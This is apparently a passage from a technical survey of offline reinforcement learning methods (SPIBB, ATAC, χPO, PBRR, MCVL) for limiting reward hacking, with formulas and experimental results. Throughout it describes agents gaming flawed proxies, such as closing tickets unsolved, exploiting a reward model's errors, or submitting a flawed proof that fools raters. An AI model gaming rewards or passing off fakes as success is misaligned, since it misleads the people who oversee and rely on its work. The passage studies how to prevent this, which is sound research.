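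The usual correction is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of an action when the data contain few examples of it. One version subtracts 1/√n from the estimate, where n is the number of times the action appears. Treatment A then scores 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57, and B scores only 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 even with a perfect record, so the agent prescribes A. (The pessimistic imitator is similarly cautious about what a person would do, not about how well an action works.) Pessimism also makes an agent pass over a rare treatment that really is better.

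### Copying the behaviour policy where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) restricts the policy rather than changing the value estimates. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the dataset. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the behaviour policy does. SPIBB gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

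Take a state that appears 100 times in the data, with N = 10.

| Action | Records | Behaviour policy | Estimated value | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.95 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.05 |

An unrestricted agent would always choose C, based on five records. SPIBB still chooses C 5% of the time and otherwise switches from A to B. A looser variant can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it would drop C if C's estimated value were poor. Laroche and colleagues have no safety guarantee for this variant, but it was even safer than the original in their experiments.

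Unlike a KL penalty, SPIBB yields a reference policy that, in any given state, never makes an action with few records more likely than it was under the behaviour policy. This protection doesn't extend to whole sequences of actions, because the new policy may visit some states more often. If it reaches a state ten times as often as the behaviour policy did, it can take a rarely recorded action there up to ten times as often.

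Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most

ζ = (4 · V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2 · |X| · |A| · 2^|X| / δ) ) − estimated gain

where V_max is the largest possible return, |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and the estimated gain is how much better the new policy looks in the data. Earlier guarantees of this type depended on the least-recorded action in the whole dataset, which usually has no records at all. In SPIBB, N is a setting that the designers choose.

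The bound is still uninformative at N = 10 in one of their test worlds, a grid of 25 squares with four moves and a discount factor of 0.95. If returns can't exceed 1 and δ is 5%, its first term is about 181. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action the method is allowed to change. Later experiments used thresholds of ten or less, so the practical case for SPIBB depends on its results in those experiments.

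### Estimating an unknown behaviour policy

SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which designers without a reference often don't have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them from how often each action was taken in each state in SPIBB's training data. If doctors chose treatment A in 60 of 100 recorded visits to a state, the estimated probability of A is 0.6. In states with no records, every action gets the same probability.

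They prove that this adds a second possible shortfall to ζ:

(2 · R_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (3 · |X| · |A| + 4 · ln(1/δ′)) / (2M) )

R_max is the largest reward in one step, M is the number of separate recorded episodes, and 2δ′ is the extra chance that the guarantee fails. An episode with a thousand steps adds only one to M, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

No choice of settings removes this term. Simão and colleagues explain that if one did, a designer could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a safe improvement on that policy. So the method can't supply a missing reference without evidence of how somebody behaved.

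This term can also be large. The experiments used random worlds with 50 states and four actions, and up to 2,000 episodes. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a return above 20, and at a δ′ of 1% the extra term for 2,000 episodes is about 16. Even so, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated behaviour policy than with the true one. With few episodes, its worst results were poor because it mostly reproduced a bad estimate.

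Another test used a simulated helicopter that has to fly towards a corner without going too fast. A behaviour policy that scores 2.27 generated 1,000 datasets of 3,000 recorded steps and another 1,000 of 10,000 steps. The table gives average scores and how often the trained policy beat the behaviour policy. The copy is a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions.

| Training | Score, 3,000 steps | Better, 3,000 steps | Score, 10,000 steps | Better, 10,000 steps |
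|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB with true policy | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with copy | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB with true policy | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB with copy | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Reward penalty for rare actions | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| No pessimism | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

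Estimating the behaviour policy reduced reliability considerably with 3,000 steps but only slightly with 10,000. With 10,000 steps, the reward penalty had a higher average than SPIBB with the copy, but its worst 1% of policies scored 0.23 or less, compared with 2.15 or less for SPIBB.

Soft-SPIBB, the best method in the table, comes from Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. It drops the fixed threshold and gives the policy a budget ε in each state:

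Σ e(a) · |π(a) − π_b(a)| ≤ ε

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, and e(a) measures the uncertainty about action a, which shrinks as records accumulate. If e(a) is proportional to 1/√n for an action with n records, changing the probability of an action with 5 records uses ten times as much of the budget as the same change to an action with 500. Without these weights, the budget would limit total variation distance, and an agent could use all of it on the best hack it knows. With them, moving probability to a hack uses a lot of the budget if the hack has few records, but not if it appears often.

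### Training against a worst-case critic

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces ATAC, a method that needs the behaviour policy's recorded actions but not its probabilities. ATAC trains two neural networks against each other, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates the value of actions. For each version of the actor, the critic learns values that fit the recorded rewards and transitions but rate the actor as low as possible relative to the behaviour policy. The actor then learns to do better under those values.

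Write f(s, a) for the critic's value of action a in state s, and f(s, π) for its average value when π chooses. The critic minimizes

L(π, f) + β · (squared mismatch between f and the data)

with L(π, f) = E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] averaged over the recorded states and actions. L is the actor's apparent advantage over the behaviour policy, and β sets how closely the critic must fit the data. The actor maximizes L.

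The proof that the result is at least as good as the behaviour policy has three steps:

1. The actor's true values fit the data perfectly. If the critic used them, L would equal the actor's true advantage, apart from a constant factor. The critic chooses the worst option, so L can't exceed that advantage.
2. An actor that copies the behaviour policy has an L of exactly zero, whatever values the critic chooses.
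3. The best actor therefore has an L of at least zero, and its true advantage is at least zero too.

This holds for every β. At β = 0, the critic ignores the rewards, and the method reduces to imitation. Suppose the doctors only gave treatment A, which works 60% of the time. The critic can assign B a success rate of zero, so switching to B has an L of −0.6 and the actor stays with A. If the records instead contain 500 uses of each treatment, with success rates of 60% for A and 80% for B, a critic that fits the data must rate always giving B as an improvement of 0.1 over the doctors' average success rate of 70%.

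Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism, because the critic uses the worst case for the difference between two policies. Other methods use the worst case for the new policy alone, which can lead them to abandon a good behaviour policy. For example, the data might show that the behaviour policy is worth between 0.3 and 0.9 and that an alternative is worth 0.4. An agent that maximizes its worst-case value switches to the alternative, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. But switching could lose 0.5, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case improvement keeps the behaviour policy.

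With a finite dataset, the guarantee weakens as β grows, because the critic starts to fit noise. In one test on a simulated one-legged robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy at every β from 0.01 to 10, while a version with ordinary pessimism beat it only in a narrow range of β. This robustness matters when designers can't safely test many settings. A separate theorem shows that, with a suitable β, ATAC can perform about as well as any policy that the data cover well. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of records, so a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as much data.

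The experiments used D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, where an expert policy scores about 100. From a mixed dataset for the one-legged robot, where the behaviour policy scored 14.9, ATAC reached 102.5. But it failed on the datasets recorded from people controlling a robotic hand. In an object-moving task, the recorded behaviour scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. In a hammering task, they scored 25.4 and 1.5.

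No other offline method in the comparison improved on the human data either. The proof assumes that the actor can represent the behaviour policy, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this assumption doesn't hold for human data. For example, a person may act on memories that the recorded state leaves out. Plain imitation scored 0.0 on the object-moving task, which fits this explanation. The guarantee of doing no worse than the recorded behaviour is therefore least secure with human data, which is often the data designers would most like to use.

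### Coverage of one good policy

For language models, the offline data are usually comparisons. The reference policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the model on a fixed set of such pairs with an implicit KL penalty for moving away from the reference. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak to prevent the model from exploiting gaps in the data. They propose χPO, a variant of DPO based on the χ² divergence.

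They measure how well the reference covers another policy π by

C(π) = E_π[ π(a)/π_ref(a) ] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives one time in ten has a C of 10. For a one-in-a-million answer, C is a million. Their Theorem 3.1 compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable λ, and leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards, the trained policy falls short of π* by at most about

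√( C(π*) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. Competing with the one-in-a-million policy therefore takes 100,000 times as many comparisons as competing with the one-in-ten policy.

The guarantee here depends only on how well π* is covered. For methods such as DPO, it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, because training might produce that policy. A language model can represent policies that always give an answer the reference almost never gives, so no realistic dataset is large enough to meet this requirement.

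χPO makes a small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under DPO's KL penalty can make an answer up to about e^(R/λ) times as likely as under the reference, while the limit for χPO is about 1 + R/λ. In the earlier example of a reference that cheats on a test once in a million attempts, the best policy at λ = 0.05 cheats 99.8% of the time under the KL penalty and about 18 times in a million under χPO's. The χPO limit also applies to good answers that are rare under the reference.

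Huang and colleagues also construct a case where no value of λ keeps DPO from failing. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1 in 2,000, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither unusual answer appears in the data. The learner then can't tell which of them is good and may guess wrong.

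If it does, DPO at λ = 0.03 almost always gives the worthless unusual answer and gets almost no reward. A larger λ makes DPO more cautious but also brings back the reference's worthless answers. DPO does best near λ = 0.15, where its reward is about 0.47. At λ = 0.03, χPO gets about 0.496 because it gives the unusual answer less than 1% of the time. Neither method identifies which unusual answer is good, but a wrong choice lowers χPO's reward much less.

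Designers still have to choose λ without knowing how well the reference covers the policy they hope to match. Huang and colleagues give a choice of λ that doesn't require this knowledge, but the bound then depends on C(π*) rather than its square root. The theorem also assumes that a single reward explains people's preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that when no single reward does, as with circular preferences, covering one good policy isn't enough for any method.

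### Thin data and a wrong reward

All of these methods address missing coverage, where the recorded rewards are right but the data contain too few examples of some actions. In reward hacking, the reward itself is wrong, and more data don't correct it. Laidlaw and colleagues draw this distinction between offline reinforcement learning and their own work. They think offline methods might prevent reward hacking, but leave the question to future work.

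Suppose a company's logs record 50,000 support tickets, with tickets closed per hour as the reward. In 5,000 of them, the worker closed the ticket without solving the problem. A pessimism penalty that shrinks as 1/√n barely affects this behaviour, since 1/√5,000 is about 0.014. SPIBB allows the agent to close every ticket unsolved, because 5,000 examples is far above any plausible count threshold. The agent is right that closing tickets unsolved raises the recorded reward, so there is no estimation error for these methods to guard against.

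If no worker had ever closed an unsolved ticket, the same methods would discourage the agent from closing one. Conservative offline learning can therefore block hacks that are missing from the data, but not those that are common in it.

The mathematics of the two problems is closely related. In both Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues and the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the possible harm is the reward's typical error under the reference multiplied by a factor that grows like √χ². Huang and colleagues study error that comes from having a limited number of comparisons, which shrinks as more are added, while in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem the error comes from the designers' choice of proxy and stays the same however much data they collect. When raters prefer flattering answers, both kinds of error are present, and more comparisons would reduce only the first, by teaching the model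 the raters' taste more exactly.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Some offline agents nevertheless behave well when their rewards are badly wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained around 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including ATAC, on 15 walking and running datasets and 15 tasks with a robotic arm.

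In one task, the one-legged robot had to hop forward quickly without falling. From several of the task's datasets, ATAC learned to hop well under all three wrong rewards. The agents often outperformed both the behaviour policy and a plain imitator, and in a few cases agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Recording in these datasets stops when the robot falls, so the data don't include what happens afterwards. A pessimistic algorithm assigns the worst value to anything outside the data, so the agent learns to avoid falling. Suppose the algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to every step after the agent leaves the data, with a discount factor of 0.99. The total discounted penalty is then 100 if the robot falls now, 37 if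 it falls after 100 steps, and 0.7 if it falls after 500. Even if every recorded reward is zero, the agent does best by staying upright as long as it can.

With reversed rewards, the agent is penalized for hopping forward, but never by more than it expects to be penalized at each step after a fall. If the data contain few ways to stay upright without moving forward, the agent hops anyway. It helped that Li and colleagues removed the final transition of each recorded fall when training on wrong rewards. That transition would have shown the agents that the episode ends there with no further reward, and they could have learned to fall to escape negative rewards.

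They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximize J(π, recorded reward) subject to never leaving the recorded states and actions

Conservative learning from offline data amounts to solving a constrained Markov decision process in which the data supply the constraint. An agent trained on a wrong reward still does well under the true reward if every policy that nearly solves this constrained problem does. Li and colleagues call this property of a dataset positive bias. A dataset can have it even when the behaviour policy was poor, as long as the bad attempts were cut short and the good ones continued.

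The property also explains the failures. In the datasets for halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so bad runs are as long as good ones. In most cases, agents trained on these datasets with wrong rewards learned at best something like imitation. One of the datasets mixes runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and agents trained on it got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. Agents were also more sensitive to the reward when the data came from many different behaviour policies, because they could stay within the data in more ways. Variety usually helps offline learning when the reward is right, but with a flawed reward it leaves the agent more bad behaviour to choose from. The choice of algorithm mattered too. CQL, a popular method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions, almost always failed with wrong rewards on the datasets for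 a two-legged walking robot.

For the robotic arm, each dataset had 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with random noise added. The agents could treat successful runs, which ended at the goal, as lasting forever, while unsuccessful runs stopped after 500 steps. ATAC trained with wrong rewards generally reached new goals at least as often as plain imitation.

These results are encouraging for designers with a flawed proxy, but the three wrong rewards aren't typical proxies. A zero or random reward gives the agent no consistent reason to prefer one recorded behaviour over another. A reversed reward gives it one, but favours what the designers least want, and the hopping datasets contained few ways to behave like that for long. A hackable proxy favours a particular bad behaviour that looks successful. If that behaviour is in the data and doesn't end the recording, the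 agent can pursue it without leaving the data, as in the support logs.

### What an offline reference can certify

A policy from conservative offline learning mostly stays among recorded states and actions, which makes it safe only if the recorded behaviour was safe. Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward.

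The data can come from people who behaved unsafely, because designers can delete the unsafe parts. Li and colleagues tested this on a set of safety tasks. They removed every transition with a recorded cost and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized method for each task, though they still incurred high costs in tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Filtering also requires someone who can recognize a bad record, which brings back the difficulty of naming every harm.

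A reference trained on the proxy reward may also learn to exploit it. In the support logs, workers closed one ticket in ten without solving it, and a policy that imitated them would do the same. An offline agent rewarded for closing tickets might do it every time. If designers then used that agent as π_ref, the penalty would keep later policies close to this behavior. The agent would score higher on the proxy than the imitator, but designers would have less reason to trust it.

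Designers could avoid this by training the reference with all rewards set to zero. The result would resemble an imitator that also plans to remain in familiar situations, which addresses the imitator's habit of drifting away after a mistake. In the hopping experiments, such agents often did better than plain imitation. Whether this works for a new dataset depends on its bias, and Li and colleagues suggest a way to estimate that. They train agents with zero, random and reversed rewards, take the lowest true return J_min among them, and compute

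J*/(J* − J_min)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If J* is 100, a J_min of 80 gives a bias of 5, and a J_min of 20 gives 1.25. But computing J_min requires running the agents and measuring their true reward, so the test is of little use when nobody can yet judge success.

In long tasks for language-model agents, two transcripts are almost never identical after the first few steps, so nearly every state has one record and SPIBB with exact counts would copy the behaviour policy everywhere. In the helicopter tests, Simão and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches, using the distance between positions and velocities. A similar count for transcripts would need a way to measure whether two hours-long sessions are alike in the ways that matter for safety. Simão and colleagues name the lack of good uncertainty estimates as the main limitation of SPIBB methods, and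 point out that methods built to encourage exploration weren't reliable enough for pessimism, which has to catch every unfamiliar case.

If nobody has done a task, the records may contain no successful attempts. An agent can sometimes succeed by combining parts of failed attempts, if one attempt reached a useful state and another continued well from there. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids any step missing from the records, even if every route to success includes one.

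## Using a weak reference for comparison or seed data instead of as a limit

A policy too weak to serve as a limit can still provide useful information. People can compare its behaviour with the agent's to find where the proxy reward is wrong. Designers can also use its behaviour as examples of the rewards the proxy gives when it isn't being hacked. Neither use restricts how far the agent can move from the weak policy.

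### Repairing the proxy through comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts from a proxy that the designers wrote and treats the true reward as this proxy plus an unknown correction, g. The method learns g in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current g. In the first round g is zero, so this policy hacks the original proxy.
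2. Record runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask people which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a neural network for g to all the comparisons so far, and return to step 1.

The fitting step assumes that people prefer run x to run y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is x's total reward minus y's. If x earns 2 points more than y, this probability is 88%.

The comparisons alone don't determine g. In the tomato-watering world, the proxy might give 100 points to a run that stays at the sprinkler and 3 points to a reference run that waters three tomatoes. People prefer the reference run, and g could account for that by either adding 100 points to the reference run or subtracting 100 points from the sprinkler. If g adds points to the reference run, the next policy copies that run and ignores the other tomatoes. If g subtracts points from the sprinkler, the other tomatoes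 keep their proxy reward, and the next policy waters them.

PBRR therefore uses a loss that favours taking points away:

L_pref(proxy + g) + w₁ · avg_agree[ g(x)² + g(y)² ] + w₂ · avg_disagree[ g(x)² ]

Here x is the run that people preferred, y is the other run, and g(x) is the total correction to the reward over run x. L_pref is small when the repaired reward predicts people's choices well. The second term averages over pairs that the original proxy ranked as people did, and discourages correcting the reward of either run. The third averages over pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It discourages correcting the reward of the preferred run, so g mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. The weights w₁ and w₂ shrink as pairs on which the proxy and people agree accumulate, which lets the comparisons override this preference for lowering rewards if the proxy was wrong in some other way.

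When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the last two terms, the agent overvalued the reference's actions and stopped exploring the rest of the tomato world. True reward was lower and less stable in all four of their environments.

### What a weak reference can reveal

Suppose an agent has four possible actions, and the reference always chooses D.

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
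| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 9 |
| D (reference) | 4 | 3 |

The agent first chooses A. People prefer D, so g lowers A's reward to below 4, and the agent switches to B. People prefer B to D, as the proxy does, so g doesn't change and the agent stays with B, never trying C, the best action. If the true rewards of B and C were swapped, the comparison between A and D alone would have led the agent to the best action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small world of each kind. Comparing behaviour with the reference can expose behaviour that is worse than the reference, but not behaviour that beats it and is still far from the best.

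The paper's Theorem 4.3 gives a guarantee of the same kind. If the policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least the reference's. The theorem assumes that people compare every possible run of the policy with every possible run of the reference and make no mistakes. It also assumes that they judge each run by its regret, meaning how much its actions lose relative to the best possible actions under the true reward. The repaired reward has to reproduce all of their comparisons, and w₁ and w₂ have to go to zero.

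The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and no reference run can have less. The repaired reward ranks the compared runs as people do, so every run of the policy has at most as much true regret as every run of the reference. Averaging over the runs proves the theorem.

This argument proves more than the theorem states, namely that the policy must be optimal if the reference has any chance of completing a run without a mistake. A reference that moves at random has such a chance in the tomato world. But people would have to compare all of the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, since a run there has 100 steps with four possible moves at each. In any realistic number of comparisons, they would see only poor runs from a random reference.

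The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will settle. For a variant of PBRR, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the reference isn't informative enough, this variant compares two other policies that could each still be optimal, which could move the agent from B to C in the example. They left the variant out of their main experiments because finding such pairs is intractable with neural networks.

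### The same reference as a comparison and as a limit

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and in the tomato world. A program, rather than people, chose between runs according to the true reward, with random errors that followed the formula above. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato environments, 1,521 in the insulin simulator and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours for one round of the pandemic task.

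Over three seeds, PBRR's policies earned more true reward than the reference in all four environments and finished level with or ahead of every alternative. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback learns the whole reward from comparisons. After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of it in three environments and level with it in traffic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six seeds for the methods that use comparisons, mostly with fewer rounds. In every environment except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons began.

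They also used the same references as limits. One agent trained on the unrepaired proxy with an occupancy penalty, as in ORPO, and they chose its divergence and λ using the true reward. PBRR did better, but it also had comparisons to learn from. In a closer test, another agent learned a correction from comparisons with the reference, using PBRR's own loss, but was also penalized for leaving the reference. It learned less from the same number of comparisons in every environment except traffic. Since the penalty was the main difference between this agent and PBRR, this is good evidence that these references were more useful for comparison than as limits.

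PBRR's results changed little when the reference was a randomly initialized neural network. A policy that picks insulin doses at random is worthless as a limit, but people can still compare its runs with those of a policy trained to save money on insulin and see that the trained policy is doing something worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a sufficient reference should be available for many tasks. That is reasonable in a simulator, but with real patients the random doses would do harm. So would the first policy trained on the flawed proxy, which PBRR has to run so that people can see the hack.

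PBRR needs an informative proxy. It didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world when a random neural network replaced the proxy. It also did worse there when the noise in the comparisons doubled, so that a choice that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

A repaired reward may also fail under further training. In the insulin simulator, a policy trained on the repaired reward for much longer than PBRR's own policies eventually got worse, although policies in the traffic and pandemic simulators did not. People compared only behaviour from earlier policies, and no penalty restrains a later policy that finds new behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for no longer than the policies that people compared.

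### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues' Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) doesn't need people to compare runs. It applies the older idea that an agent should judge a change in its goals by its current goals. Similarly, a person may refuse an addictive drug because a life of addiction would be bad by their present values, even though they might value the drug above everything once addicted.

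MCVL works with agents that store their experience and train on it repeatedly. A single piece of experience, called a transition, consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent learns a reward model, which predicts the proxy reward of each action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward from then on. If a new transition brings about the reward that the model predicted, the agent stores it. If the reward is surprising, MCVL does the following:

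1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It simulates the two resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and value function, which neither copy can change.
3. It stores the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

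The score of a simulated run of n steps is

Σ γ^t · R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n · Q̂(s_n, a_n)

where the sum covers the first n steps, R̂ is the reward model and Q̂ is the value function.

In Box Moving, the agent first learns in the safe version, without the faulty square's five points, so it does not expect them when it later receives them. The copy that trains on them learns to keep pressing the square, which pushes the box down. The reward model gives this policy a low score, so MCVL discards the transition.

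MCVL doesn't reject every surprising transition. In a control version of the same world, pressing the square doesn't interfere with pushing the box up. Opryshko and colleagues report that MCVL stored every transition in this version and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that discarded all surprising transitions failed to reach the best performance in Box Moving, because some of them are useful.

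The agent also has to train the copies for long enough. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the policy before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only when the value function starts to favour the hack, and by then the score favours it too. In the main experiments, each copy trained for between 500 and 10,000 steps.

### The 2ε guarantee

Let π₊ be the policy that trains on the new transition and π₀ the one that doesn't. Suppose that the score Ĵ of each policy is within ε of its true return. If MCVL stores the transition, then Ĵ(π₊) ≥ Ĵ(π₀), and so

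J(π₊, R) ≥ Ĵ(π₊) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π₀) − ε ≥ J(π₀, R) − 2ε

Storing the transition therefore lowers the forecast true return by at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise that return by more than 2ε.

Opryshko and colleagues also bound ε. If the simulation is exact and long enough to average out chance, then

ε ≤ ((1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)) · ε_R + γ^n · ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function relative to the true reward. With their usual gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, errors of 0.05 and 1 give an ε of about 1. A stored transition could then cost up to 2 points of return, where the highest possible return is 20.

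ε_R and ε_Q are worst-case errors over all situations, including those missing from the agent's training data, where a new hack is likely to be. The guarantee also covers one transition at a time. If the agent stores 100 surprising transitions, each can cause a loss of up to 2ε, so the guarantee only limits the total loss to 200ε, which is too loose to be useful.

### Seven tasks and the role of clean data

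Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in the four gridworlds from their study of penalty weights and on three simulated robots. They gave each robot a way to earn an unintended bonus. A robotic arm got 50 points for keeping its tip in a small fixed region for 15 steps. A four-legged robot got a bonus, as if its motion sensor had failed, when it hit the ground hard while running. A two-legged robot got one for running with its front end close to the ground.

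Over ten seeds, MCVL performed about as well on the true reward as an oracle trained on it in all seven tasks, including Rocks and Diamonds, where no λ had ranked the oracle first. The same learning algorithms without MCVL hacked the proxy. Screening made training take 1.8 times as long for the arm, 3.0 times for the four-legged robot and 4.2 times for the two-legged one.

MCVL depends on seed data, a first batch of transitions that contains no hacks. For the gridworlds, the designers collected it in safe versions of the environments. For the robots, random actions were enough, because a random policy is bad at hacking and hardly ever triggers the bonus. In Box Moving, MCVL without seed data did no better than the unscreened agent. After 300 training steps in the safe version, it avoided the hack with every random seed.

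One experiment suggests that most of MCVL's success came from the seed data. Opryshko and colleagues trained a reward model on the seed data, stopped updating it, and let the agent train on its predictions without screening. This agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In a sixth, Absent Supervisor, nine of its ten runs did worse than the oracle's worst run, while MCVL matched the oracle.

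The frozen reward model also failed in Tomato Watering, but MCVL succeeded there only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. The frozen model had no such simulator, so the clearest evidence that screening itself matters comes from one small gridworld. In one seed with the four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, and the agent's true performance collapsed while its predicted return rose above what was achievable.

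Discarding hacks also worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward. Training on punished transitions teaches both copies to avoid the hack, so their scores no longer show whether a new transition would lead to it. But *Steering RL Training* reports that penalties prevented hacking better than screening did for language models trained on coding tasks. Those experiments used a monitor to identify hacks, so detection probably didn't depend on predicting what a copy would learn. With less accurate monitors, penalties hurt coding performance more than screening did.

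### When people can't judge the outcome

With PBRR, we have to trust the people who compare the runs, but we don't have to trust the reference. These people don't have to score the runs or know how to do the task. Someone who can't assess an agent's research may still notice that the agent deleted files and the reference didn't.

The method fails if the hack looks like success. Suppose the agent writes a proof with a hidden flaw, while the reference admits that it can't solve the problem. A rater who misses the flaw prefers the agent's run. The proxy also scores that run higher, so the w₁ term in PBRR's loss discourages any correction to the reward for flawed proofs. A weak reference makes this mistake more likely, because an honest failure looks poor next to a convincing fake. The experiment with noisier comparisons didn't test this problem, because its mistakes were random, and random mistakes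 tend to cancel out over many comparisons, unlike mistakes that all the raters share.

Comparisons also reveal little about faults that both policies have. If the agent and the reference both close support tickets without solving them, people may choose between their runs on other grounds, and those choices would not lead g to lower the reward for closing unsolved tickets.

Long tasks are harder to compare because raters might have to find the one moment in hours of activity when the agent got around a restriction. Shorter excerpts are easier to read, but people may prefer an excerpt because it ends in a promising position. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that common methods of learning rewards highly reward states from which people expect good results later, even if nothing good has happened yet. An agent trained on such a reward may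 seek the promising position and stay there.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a similar failure even with whole runs. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato world, the reward that one agent learned from scratch favored entering a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one square and left the other tomatoes dry. PBRR avoided this mistake in their experiments.

### When the seed data already contain the error

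MCVL doesn't require anyone to judge each new outcome, but someone has to ensure that the seed data are free of hacks. In the earlier example of support logs, workers closed one ticket in ten without solving it. A reward model trained on those logs predicts the usual reward for closing an unsolved ticket. When the agent receives that reward, it matches the prediction, so the agent stores the transition without a check. A check wouldn't help, because the score already counts closed tickets as good.

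Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model has learned to value boosts, MCVL won't reject that behaviour. They suggest simpler tasks, filtered runs or human demonstrations as other sources of seed data. Filtering still requires someone who can recognize a hack, but only in the seed data rather than in everything the agent does later.

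If the seed data comes from a simpler task, the reward model has to remain accurate on the harder one. The MCVL experiments give some reason to doubt that it will. In the Absent Supervisor environment, increasing the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten changed only the agent's observations, yet MCVL detected hacks less consistently. It also became less reliable when two walls were removed, which opened a new path to the goal. A new task for a language-model agent would usually differ from its seed data far more than these variations did.

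An unsolved problem is harder still, because every attempt in the seed data fails. If all the attempts earn zero reward, an ideal reward model predicts zero everywhere and both copies score zero. MCVL stores transitions that produce a tie, so it would accept the first success whether the agent had solved the problem or cheated on the test. If the seed data also reward routine work, a policy that gives it up to pursue the solution scores lower, and MCVL rejects the transition even if the solution is honest. A Lean proof checker could tell an honest solution from a cheat, but designers who have one have little need for MCVL's screening.
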